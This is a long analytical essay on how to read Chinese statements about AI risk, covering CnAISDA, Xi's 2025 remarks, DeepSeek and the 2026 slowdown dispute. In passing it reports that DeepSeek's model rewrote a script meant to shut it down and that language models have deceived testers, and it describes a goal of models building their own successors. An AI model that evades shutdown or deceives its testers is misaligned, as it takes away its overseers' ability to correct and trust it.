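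Of the suggested strategic aims, gaining influence in developing countries best fits something a scientist has said. Xue told the Sanders panel that it would be "frightening" if a few countries and companies had the most powerful tools and everyone else had nothing. Chinese diplomats say much the same. But Xue was asking for wider access to AI, and that request may be strategic even if his warnings about losing control of AI are not.

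The argument about chips is mostly an inference. Qing Yuan complained about export controls in *Qiushi*, and people at the 2026 World AI Conference argued that a shortage of computing power hurts safety testing. An American could reasonably suspect that some Chinese talk of safety is meant to get the controls lifted. But neither Xue nor Zeng mentioned chips or export controls in their remarks on Capitol Hill, where such a request would have been most useful.

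There is a little more evidence about access to research, and it does involve scientists. In July 2024 Shanghai AI Lab and a group of policy advisers published a report that asked governments to treat the results of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk, as public goods, paying for them and distributing them widely. A laboratory that was behind its foreign rivals would benefit from this. But Americans have made similar requests. In May 2026 *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* proposed that top scientists from both countries share technical information.

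Whether such sharing would harm the United States depends on what it shared. Sheehan says that during the Cold War the US gave the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations because it was safer if both sides had it, but that no equivalent exists for AI. The suspicion has some basis, because some safety methods also make a model more useful, since a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product.

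The boldest claim is that China wants to slow America down. The lawyer Michael Rosen wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign through Sanders against American data centres. His only evidence of a link between Sanders and Beijing is that Xue and Zeng joined the panel. Sanders had called for a moratorium on data centres in March, a month before the panel, and neither of his Chinese guests mentioned data centres. Rosen also describes chip smuggling and Chinese companies' efforts to copy American models, which may show how badly some companies want to catch up but are not evidence of why Zeng talks about extinction.

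Bessent made a more cautious version of the claim during the Beijing summit in May, when he said that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is plausible, since a government that is behind has more to gain from rules. But Lee notes that China's foreign ministry rejected a coordinated slowdown in September, which is odd if the purpose was to slow America. A strategist might still reject a slowdown that bound both countries and welcome one that bound only Americans.

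Fox News quoted Congressman Pat Harrigan, who objected to the Sanders panel because "the same China" had just blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up. He did not connect Xue or Zeng with that decision, and his argument needs some reason to think the two men were acting for the officials who made it.

### Wong and Fedasiuk on standards

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) gives the most developed version of the strategic case. It appeared in *War on the Rocks*, a national security magazine, three weeks after the Sanders panel. Wong and Fedasiuk are fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and Fedasiuk used to advise the State Department on relations with China.

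Wong and Fedasiuk first argue that China would benefit commercially if other countries adopted its rules for AI, because Chinese products would already comply with them and American ones would not. They describe several ways the rules could spread. Chinese authorities submitted 505 proposals to the two main international standards bodies in 2025, many of them about AI and the internet, and Chinese organisations tried to lead work on 285 international standards. China has also made agreements with other governments, including one with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to launch an AI safety network in 2026.

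Wong and Fedasiuk think the sale of infrastructure matters most. Since 2017 Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries. A ministry with Huawei equipment in its data centre and Chinese consultants may copy Chinese rules just for convenience. Its software developers will then get used to Chinese models, and the next contract will probably go to a Chinese company too.

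The rules that worry Wong and Fedasiuk are mainly about content. TC260's 2024 requirements tell developers to sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and to reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information. If other countries demanded similar audits, an American company would have to pay for a separate version of its model, give up the market, or comply and suppress answers that Beijing dislikes. Wong and Fedasiuk compare this with the experience of Google, which entered China with a censored search engine in 2006, left in 2010, and dropped a later plan to return after its employees protested. They also cite Apple, which has delayed several AI features in the European Union because of the bloc's digital competition law. If regulators as open as those in Brussels can cause such delays, they argue, opaque regulators who follow Beijing's model will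 cause more.

Wong and Fedasiuk explain well what the Chinese government could gain, but there is less evidence that it has gained it. A count of proposals does not show how many succeeded, and they acknowledge a debate about whether China is only trying to maximise the number. The $22 billion includes telephone networks and surveillance systems. They mention plans for joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia but name no country that has adopted Chinese audits of training data, so much of their argument is about what would happen if countries did.

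Wong and Fedasiuk mention the scientists only in their first paragraph, as two unnamed "top Chinese AI experts" who had appeared at the Sanders panel, "touting China's contributions to AI safety and cooperation". This is a fair description of Xue, who spent some of his time explaining Chinese regulation, but less so of Zeng, who mentioned one set of Chinese rules and talked mostly about superintelligence and human nature.

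The rest of the article would be just as convincing if neither man had ever spoken about AI. Zeng's fear of extinction will not make Chinese censorship rules more attractive to Cambodia. Wong and Fedasiuk could answer that his warnings help China look responsible, and they argue that China gains diplomatically even if its engagement is "more performative than substantive". But Zeng's warnings could help Chinese diplomats whether or not he intended them to.

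Wong and Fedasiuk also disagree with those who thought Sanders should not have invited the two men. They want the United States to take part in international work on AI rules and look for common ground with countries such as Japan, Singapore and Britain. Taken as a whole, their argument supports having more Americans at such meetings.

Other writers make parts of the same case. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, warn that China is exporting its model of AI governance, and are mainly concerned about freedom of speech. Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, list "international signaling on AI safety" as one of five parts of China's AI strategy, alongside the expansion of its technology companies abroad. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence operations,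 funded their study. Rosen, Wong and Fedasiuk are all fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, so their agreement is somewhat less independent than it looks.

### China at Bletchley

Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 shows how hard it can be to separate the motives. The Chinese government sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher. China then joined the United States, the European Union and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which says many AI risks are "inherently international in nature." MIRI quotes that line and counts the declaration among the promising signals.

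Sheehan more cautiously pointed out that the declaration imposed no new requirements and that signing it ensured China kept its place in international discussions of AI. A government would have signed whether it was frightened of AI or cared only about keeping that place, so an observer who was undecided before the summit should have been almost as undecided after it.

Signing would have been stronger evidence of concern about AI risk if it had required the government to let foreign inspectors test advanced models, because a government that wanted only a place in the talks would have hesitated. But even a government that feared AI might have refused to admit them.

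The Carnegie Endowment reports that after Bletchley, Chinese policy entrepreneurs developed CnAISDA as a body that could join international conversations about frontier risks and still fit China's domestic politics. This doesn't settle whether the statements are strategic positioning, because China needed such a body to keep its place in those conversations but would also have needed one to address the risks.

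Yao and his colleagues had asked for much more at the first IDAIS meeting a few weeks earlier. Their proposed rules on registration and shutdown would have bound Chinese companies, and the governments at Bletchley agreed to nothing similar. A cynic could say that Yao risked little by proposing rules that nobody was about to adopt. That may be so, but showing it would require evidence about Yao, which Wu's reasons for signing a different document don't provide.

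### Useful, true and perhaps believed

A statement that helps China can still be true. Xue told the Sanders panel that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". The claim suits a country that wants to take part in safety work, but it is also true of an AI system that could copy itself across borders. Anyone who reads the statements as strategic also has to explain the warnings that scientists gave only to Chinese audiences, which could bring China little advantage abroad.

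People may also come to believe what they first said for convenience, and governments can change in a similar way. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese leaders once treated climate change as mostly someone else's problem and now sincerely believe in it.

China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits on its emissions. Its economy was growing so fast that peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent. Some Chinese commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy", in which the West was using climate change to hold China back. In 2006, after a four-year study, twelve government agencies reported that climate change was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food security. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and the talk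 of conspiracy stopped.

Chan thinks that energy security cannot fully explain the change. A government that only wanted to import less oil and gas would have no reason to move away from coal, which China has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel and cement. He expects Chinese officials to take large-scale AI risks more seriously when they see them as a danger to China rather than a foreign demand. They would not have to believe that superintelligence is near. The column in Jewish World Review identifies the same obstacle and says that someone must persuade Chinese officials that AI safety "is not another name for holding China back".

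The dates in Chan's account show that a government can believe its scientists and still bargain hard. In a 2007 speech, a year after the national assessment, China's president Hu Jintao still insisted that developed countries should cut emissions first and that growth was the priority for developing ones. An observer could have been badly wrong to conclude from this speech that Chinese officials did not believe their own scientists. Someone who judges Chinese beliefs about AI from diplomats' speeches today could make the same mistake.

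But the comparison works less well for AI in several respects. Chan's evidence of belief is weaker than it looks, because smog in Chinese cities also gave officials a strong reason to burn less coal. Belief also has not produced as much restraint as outsiders want. In September 2025 Xi promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent by 2035, according to SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025). Two months later Climate Action Tracker's *China* (2025) rated the country's overall effort "highly insufficient". Breakthrough Journal's *Six Things the Climate Movement Gets Wrong About China* notes that China has the largest carbon-intensive industries as well as the largest low-carbon ones, and that its export controls on battery know-how are slowing the spread of clean technology. Even if China were convinced that AI is dangerous, it might similarly keep its best safety tools to itself.

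A more basic difference is that climate policy gave China something to sell. Chinese companies now make most of the world's solar panels, batteries and electric cars, so the country could profit from cutting its emissions. Slowing AI offers no comparable product to replace what companies would give up. The change on climate was also slow. Eighteen years passed between the founding of the UN panel and China's national assessment, and the scientists who worry about AI may not have that long.

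Chan also acknowledges that the authorities may have censored climate denial, in which case its disappearance does not prove that the deniers changed their minds. The stronger language that *Qiushi* used in November 2026 warrants similar caution. It could be the start of the kind of change Chan describes, but one essay in a Party journal is much weaker evidence than a study by twelve agencies.

### The same suspicion in reverse

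Chinese writers suspect Western warnings of serving Western interests. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay for *China Daily*, Dong (2025) describes scientists and policymakers from many countries nodding gravely when Geoffrey Hinton told a Shanghai conference that AI might threaten human survival. Dong asks why people who agree about such a threat go back to competing as soon as the conference ends, and proposes that defining the risk has become part of the competition.

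Dong argues that nobody can show conclusively whether the greatest risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something else, whereas the blast of a nuclear weapon and the indicators of climate change can be measured. Each party can therefore choose a definition of AI risk that suits it. When Americans emphasise existential risk from frontier models, they make Silicon Valley's companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthy AI, where they can use their experience of regulating data. Companies emphasise the problems they are best at solving, and computer scientists, philosophers and economists emphasise those that suit their own professions.

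Dong includes China in this. Dong calls the idea that AI safety is a global public good, the theme of Shanghai AI Lab's 2024 report, "a narrative that challenges Western dominance". A Chinese state newspaper printed this account, which puts the strategic reading more plainly than most Western critics have.

The argument applies to everyone who defines AI risk. If every definition benefits the people who propose it, a reader cannot use self-interest to tell which definitions are wrong. Dong partly accepts this and says that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. Some risks are also easier to measure than Dong allows. Concordia AI, for instance, counted how often DeepSeek's model rewrote a script that would have shut it down.

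Dong's own conclusion is also convenient for China. Dong thinks a single framework for governing AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and would let countries try competing models, which would suit a government that dislikes foreign rules. In 2026 CISS, the Tsinghua centre that republished Dong's essay, carried a more hopeful one that found signs the two countries were beginning to agree that AI safety and security are important.

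Chinese state media use a cruder version of the argument. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) concluded that American executives who called for a slowdown wanted to protect their market dominance, because their companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. Comparing words with conduct is reasonable, and an outsider would test Zhou Bowen or DeepSeek the same way. But *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who said that both supporters and opponents of an American slowdown were trying to contain China. By that reasoning, no American position could count as evidence of good faith. Similarly, no Chinese position could count as evidence of good faith to Americans who see Zeng's call to slow down as a trick and the Chinese government's refusal to slow down as proof of its ambition.

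Western readers sometimes examine the motives of their own side. Transformer traced American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan and the American technology and defence industries took notice. Samm Sacks told the publication that people should ask "who and what agendas does rivalry serve?" Her question applies to some of the Sanders panel's critics, who included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to Semafor. Andreessen has an obvious interest in faster AI development, just as Xue has one in China's reputation, but having an interest doesn't show that either of them is wrong.

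Wong and Fedasiuk are less suspicious of an American company than of Chinese officials. They write that Washington may be moving away from light regulation since Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could exploit previously unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale. They do not ask what Anthropic gained from the announcement, although an AI company benefits when governments and customers think its models are powerful. They may have been right not to, because others can check whether the flaws exist. Others can also check Zeng's claim that language models have deceived their testers, and the result will not depend on whom the claim helps.

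## How DeepSeek and the official initiatives of 2025 changed the readings

In 2024 the usual reasons for distrusting Chinese statements about AI safety depended on China being behind. ChatGPT had surprised China's leaders in November 2022, a month after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. Sceptics could say that China gave up nothing by calling for caution, because no Chinese company had a frontier model to hold back, or that China hoped to catch up by getting the United States to slow down. Either explanation could be true whether or not Yao and Zeng believed what they said.

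Official talks did little to remove the suspicion. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the United States sent some of its most technical people to discuss AI safety when the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's delegation had other priorities, and the talks stalled.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones. If Chinese scientists had been issuing warnings because China was behind, the warnings should have faded as the gap closed. They should also have become vaguer, since rules on frontier models would now bind a Chinese company.

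The warnings continued. On 26 July 2025 Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AGI was coming faster than people had imagined. He added that experts thought it might become smarter than humans and hard to control, according to gmt8press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025). His reported wording was calmer than at the same conference a year earlier, when he had compared advanced AI to a new species and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". But he was still making the same argument in front of Chinese officials and companies.

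R1 was an imperfect test, because China had caught up less than the excitement suggested. Phoenix Technology's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of a leaked transcript, reports that DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng put the lag behind the United States at 12 to 18 months when he spoke to investors in May 2026. A sceptic could therefore say that China still had a reason to want the United States to slow down. But China's leaders came to see their position differently in early 2025. Singer and Sheehan describe them as surprised by DeepSeek's success and newly confident, and any strategy of using safety warnings to slow the United States should depend on how far behind those leaders think they are.

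A sceptic could also still read the statements as strategic but attribute them to a different motive. Donald Trump rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the following month Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris AI summit. China could now gain by looking like the more responsible power. This is plausible, but if safety talk serves China's interests both when China is behind and when it has caught up, the strategic reading no longer predicts when that talk will stop.

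### Looser when behind, tighter when strong

Singer and Sheehan's July 2025 paper gives a reason to expect strengthening rather than fading. They argue that China's leaders leave companies fairly free and use technology to drive growth when they think the country is technologically weak, and reassert control when they think it is strong. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

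| Era | How leaders saw China's AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes, large fines |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
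| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | At the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Unclear |

The clearest example of loosening is the 2023 rule on generative AI. In April regulators proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output, which no company could do. Scholars published suggested changes, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and regulators accepted many of the suggestions in the July version. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

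The account fits some eras better than others. Singer and Sheehan say that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, when DeepSeek looked strong and the economy did not. But in the first era growth was healthy while leaders thought China was behind, and the crackdown began in 2020, a poor year for growth. Confidence seems to explain more of the pattern than growth does, though the two causes would be hard to separate with only three completed eras.

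Singer and Sheehan make no firm forecast for the period after DeepSeek. Confidence pushed leaders towards control, while the weak economy gave them reason to leave companies alone. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year. Some signs of control had already appeared. Authorities in Zhejiang, the company's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly handed in their passports. New rules also required companies to label AI-generated content from September 2025.

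The cyclical account implies that officials will talk more about AI risk as China gets stronger, because a stronger position gives them room to. This is roughly what happened in 2025. But the control that leaders reasserted in 2020 was mostly over information and large companies, and had little to do with AI escaping human control. Scientists' warnings also multiplied in 2023 and 2024, when policy was loose. Singer and Sheehan attribute some of this increase to the growing international discussion of AI safety. The cycle may therefore explain when officials take up a warning, but not why scientists first gave it.

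Tighter control would also make new statements harder to interpret. Singer and Sheehan expected companies to become more hesitant to go against the Party's unstated preferences on frontier safety. If scientists feel the same pressure, a warning in a confident period is more likely to have official approval, which makes it weaker evidence of what the speaker privately thinks.

### CnAISDA, February 2025

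CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris summit, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs CnAISDA's origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents.

CnAISDA's founders had the idea well before DeepSeek's success. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark's comments led several Chinese panellists to say that they would welcome a Chinese institute. After the Third Plenum clause in July, groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name almost identical to the one CnAISDA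 eventually took.

Nobody won the competition. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, among them Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and research groups under the industry ministry. Tsinghua is its centre, and CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are there. Singer and colleagues think this structure suited the Party because the Party did not have to choose a winner and kept its options open.

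As of June 2025, CnAISDA's main job was to speak for China abroad. Its members could meet foreign safety institutes outside the United Nations, where China usually prefers to negotiate, without Chinese companies having to accept any new requirements. CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including for whether the models would help someone make dangerous chemicals.

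The founders also seem to have adjusted their language for foreigners. CnAISDA's website was only in English. CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. A document from the Paris event mentions existential risk in both languages, but the English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose such a risk. The Chinese text calls only for early warnings about them, which is vaguer because nobody has to decide in advance what level of danger is too high.

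Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who presented CnAISDA to the world, was willing to disagree with Western safety researchers. She argued in the *South China Morning Post* that open-source models, though easier to misuse, make problems easier to find. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Her argument was also convenient for China, which has many of the leading open-source developers.

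Singer and colleagues thought CnAISDA's founders were sincere and called its creation a significant victory for them. They were much less sure of the government's sincerity, and thought it supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. This mixed reading fits an association that has government support but no power over companies. Others, including AI Frontiers, were less impressed. That July, Colville still called the convergence with the West imagined, and CnAISDA's lack of power over companies gave him little reason to reconsider.

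### Xi's remarks in April

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. Xi warned that AI could bring "unprecedented risks and challenges", and the official summary called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. A month earlier, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said that AI might open Pandora's box.

The timing of Xi's remarks was evidence against the idea that only countries that are behind in AI worry about its risks. Xi and Premier Li Qiang had both met Liang in the weeks after R1, and the leadership was pressing for AI to spread through the economy as fast as possible, yet Xi still spoke of unprecedented risks. He was also addressing the Politburo, not a foreign conference, although the Party published the summary and knew that foreigners would read it.

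Singer and colleagues found this session more encouraging than anything else the government had said. They thought it gave CnAISDA's mission significant credibility and might lead to regulation. They also suggested that China's success in AI could make its leaders more worried. When the best models were American, most Chinese citizens could not use them, and an accident would probably have started abroad. Once Chinese laboratories reached the frontier, a dangerous system could appear first in China, and Chinese officials would have to deal with it.

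This is a good argument, but Xi did not specify which risks he meant. Unemployment, deepfakes and cyberattacks would all fit. He is not known to have mentioned loss of control until July 2026, so those who were unconvinced in April 2025 had reasonable grounds. The practical part of the summary has lasted better and is now standard language, repeated in both *Qiushi* texts of 2026. The regulation that Singer and colleagues thought possible has so far come mostly as guidance, beginning with Framework 2.0 in September 2025.

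### The Action Plan of July

Singer and colleagues had named the July conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders discussed frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

Li Qiang opened the conference on 26 July, and China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, three days after the White House published its own plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan has thirteen points. In the one on safety, China asks countries to assess risks, build testing systems, share information about threats and invest in safety research. Most of the others concern infrastructure, data, open-source development, standards and help for poorer countries. Li also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

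The result was mixed by the standard that Singer and colleagues had set. The premier spent time on the subject, and the plan includes testing and threat-sharing, the kind of measures safety researchers want. But it is addressed to the whole world and imposes no obligations on Chinese developers. Observers who read China's statements as a bid for influence would have expected almost exactly this document and timing. Those who thought China's leaders were worried about AI could point to the safety section, but would have trouble explaining why it was so small a part of the plan.

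The plan therefore gave neither side much reason to change its view. That October, Sheehan and Singer reported growing Chinese concern about loss of control, but they relied mainly on Framework 2.0 rather than the plan. In 2026, Wong and Fedasiuk still saw China's governance work as a commercial and diplomatic offensive. Yao and Zheng Nanning had been more specific than Premier Li at the same conference, so an analyst who listened only to Li would have underestimated how much of the discussion was about loss of control.

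### Does China expect AGI?

A more basic objection is that a government that does not expect AGI has little reason to fear it, and many Western observers were sure that China did not expect it. Thompson recalls that for a long time several AI experts insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and laboratories were not putting serious money and computing power into building a machine smarter than human experts. Loke contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

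Official policy provided good evidence for this view, because its goals do not require a belief in superintelligence. China's main AI programme, "AI+", aims to put AI into existing industries. Doctors have used DeepSeek's models to help plan treatment, and hotel groups have used them for customer service. Liaoning, a province with a lot of heavy industry, set a target for the size of its AI sector by 2027.

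Government programmes are a poor guide to what companies and researchers want. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in a speech titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" that AGI now appeared inevitable. In October Helen Toner, then interim head of CSET, told NBC News for *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* that it was "wrong" to claim that America was chasing AGI while China focused solely on applications. She said that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence, though among companies the interest was mainly at smaller ones such as DeepSeek.

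Other specialists in the same article were more cautious about Alibaba. Irene Zhang pointed out that Wu's vision of superintelligence ran on cloud computing, which Alibaba sells, and Sheehan agreed that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". They were right to be suspicious of the speech, but this does not weaken Toner's point, which relied on a much longer record. Liang had told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that DeepSeek's destination was AGI, so anyone who followed the company closely could have known this before it became famous.

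Chinese interest in AGI was also easy to see by early 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Tsinghua and the AI company Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Yet in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a 2026 episode of Ross Douthat's podcast, a guest repeated a weaker version of the earlier denial, saying that one doesn't hear much about AGI in China but acknowledging that some founders talk like their American counterparts.

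### Liang's leaked remarks

The best evidence about DeepSeek came from an online meeting with investors in May 2026. A 42-page transcript began to circulate in July. In the Chinese commentary *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, Yao Yun (2026) reported finding no original recording, and a note in the file said that software had transcribed the audio without separating the speakers. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had not confirmed that the transcript was genuine. But an institution that had invested in the company vouched for it to Li and Wen (2026), who wrote *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* for China's *National Business Daily*. Bloomberg Law had reported in May, before the leak, that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors he was aiming for AGI. Individual sentences in the transcript may be wrong, but there is little reason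 to doubt its main message.

Liang described the path to AGI as a staircase. The first steps were models that reason at length, then agents that carry out tasks. The next was continual learning, which would let a model keep gaining knowledge after training. After that he expected a "singularity", when a model could research and develop its own next version, and finally robots that work in the physical world.

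Liang told an investor that there would be no critical point, though progress might become non-linear as AI sped up AI research, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. An English reader who sees only the word "singularity" may instead imagine a sudden explosion. Liang said DeepSeek's first priority for each model was now to help its staff build the next one, ahead of being useful to customers. His models still worked alongside people, but his stated goal would cross the red line on self-improvement that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024.

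Liang was raising money, so he, like Wu, had a reason to describe a grand future. But he also told investors that serious commercialisation was a long way off and that DeepSeek would not try to maximise its profits, which is unlikely to attract people who only want a return. Tencent Technology's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* reports that he put in 20 billion yuan of his own money, out of more than 50 billion raised. His remarks are therefore much better evidence of belief than Wu's speech, which cost Alibaba nothing and was followed by a rise in its share price.

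They are weak evidence about the Chinese government. A national AI investment fund contributed 1 billion yuan to the same round, about 2 percent of the total. That shows official support for DeepSeek, but the fund's managers might want a share in a successful company whatever they think about AGI. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every development into a story about AGI, whereas China's political leaders look at new evidence without that story in mind.

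People who expect AGI do not always fear it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in nearly four hours. But investors may simply not have asked, and Liang has put his name to a paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents potentially untrustworthy. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, offered Thompson another explanation. He thinks Chinese companies are more committed to AGI than most observers believe, but see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security.

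The old denials were therefore wrong about DeepSeek but may still be partly right about the government. They never had much bearing on Yao, who plainly expects AGI. Officials can worry about losing control of AI without believing in AGI, since the May 2026 guidelines on agents address that risk in products companies already sell.

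## The slowdown dispute of autumn 2026 as a test

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that asked AI companies to slow development of their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the idea. Amodei wrote that America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted Washington to stop the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also asked for a crackdown on chip smuggling, on Chinese use of data centres abroad and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

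By autumn 2026, Chinese scientists had been asking for restraint for years. An American company was now asking for it too, on terms that would hurt China. The three readings led to different forecasts of what the scientists and their government would do.

### What each reading predicted

The sincere reading implies that the scientists would keep warning about loss of control after Chinese officials attacked the essay. It does not imply that they would support Amodei, since someone can fear losing control of AI and still object to a plan that would leave Chinese laboratories short of chips. But they should be willing to name some limit on AI that they would accept. The reading implies nothing about how the officials would act.

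If the state-signal reading is correct, then within weeks of the foreign ministry's response the scientists should have issued fewer warnings or added the officials' complaints about American containment to them.

The strategic reading predicts different responses depending on China's aim. If China wanted to slow America down, its officials should have welcomed the promise of American restraint and objected only to the chip controls. If it mainly wanted a say in international rules, they should have rejected the American plan and promoted a Chinese or UN one.

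The Chinese government's rejection of the essay was the least useful part of the test because it was compatible with all three readings. Early Western commentary still concentrated on it.

### "Fearmongering" and the "Cold War script"

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered a question about the essay. As Qi quotes him, he asked all parties to promote open and inclusive AI, and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good governance. English reports generally say that he dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". It was clear whom he meant, but his words were more general. He neither denied that AI might escape human control nor discussed whether slowing down would make anyone safer.

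The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Trump was also attacking the idea. Lee reports that he denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

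*Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War script" and quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation but proposed restrictions to hold China back. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan heads, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". These objections concern Amodei's terms and motives, and someone who feared AI as much as he does could make all of them.

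The newspaper did not deny the danger either. On the same day, Chen Qingrui (2026) wrote in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that declaring a winner would clearly not make shared AI risks any less real.

The official reaction counts against the idea that China was using safety talk to slow America down. The most prominent people in American AI had just offered to slow down, and Chinese officials attacked them for it. A defender of that idea could reply that Beijing saw no chance of Trump agreeing, so it lost nothing by attacking. The episode is easily consistent with the other strategic aim, a larger say in international rules. In editorials, *Global Times* and *China Daily* complained that Amodei's plan would shut China out of governing AI.

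The chip controls may explain why the reaction was so harsh. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. Some mainstream Chinese media covered their statements, but Sheehan and Zhuang found no official response and no major policy debate until Amodei's essay in September. They conclude that when someone combines a technology proposal with an attack on the Chinese Communist Party, the Party will always answer the attack. The contrast with the summer supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because Amodei's essay was also more prominent than the earlier statements and appeared less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington.

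### Chen's essay and Framework 3.0

Two other Chinese texts came out within two days of Amodei's, so they may look like replies. The first was the essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September in *Cybersecurity Magazine*, a journal affiliated with the internet regulator, the CAC. The second was the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 14 September.

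Neither Chen's essay nor the framework is likely to be a reply. The essay sets out six categories of risk, which he is unlikely to have worked out overnight, and the framework is a document of about 130 pages in two languages. Both are better evidence of officials' existing views on AI than of their views on slowing it down.

Chen put political security first. He warned that hostile forces use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake about a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. According to The Straits Times, he also wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could threaten China's critical infrastructure. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more technology made in China, but not a slowdown. Chen was worried about AI, but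 mostly about how China's enemies might use it.

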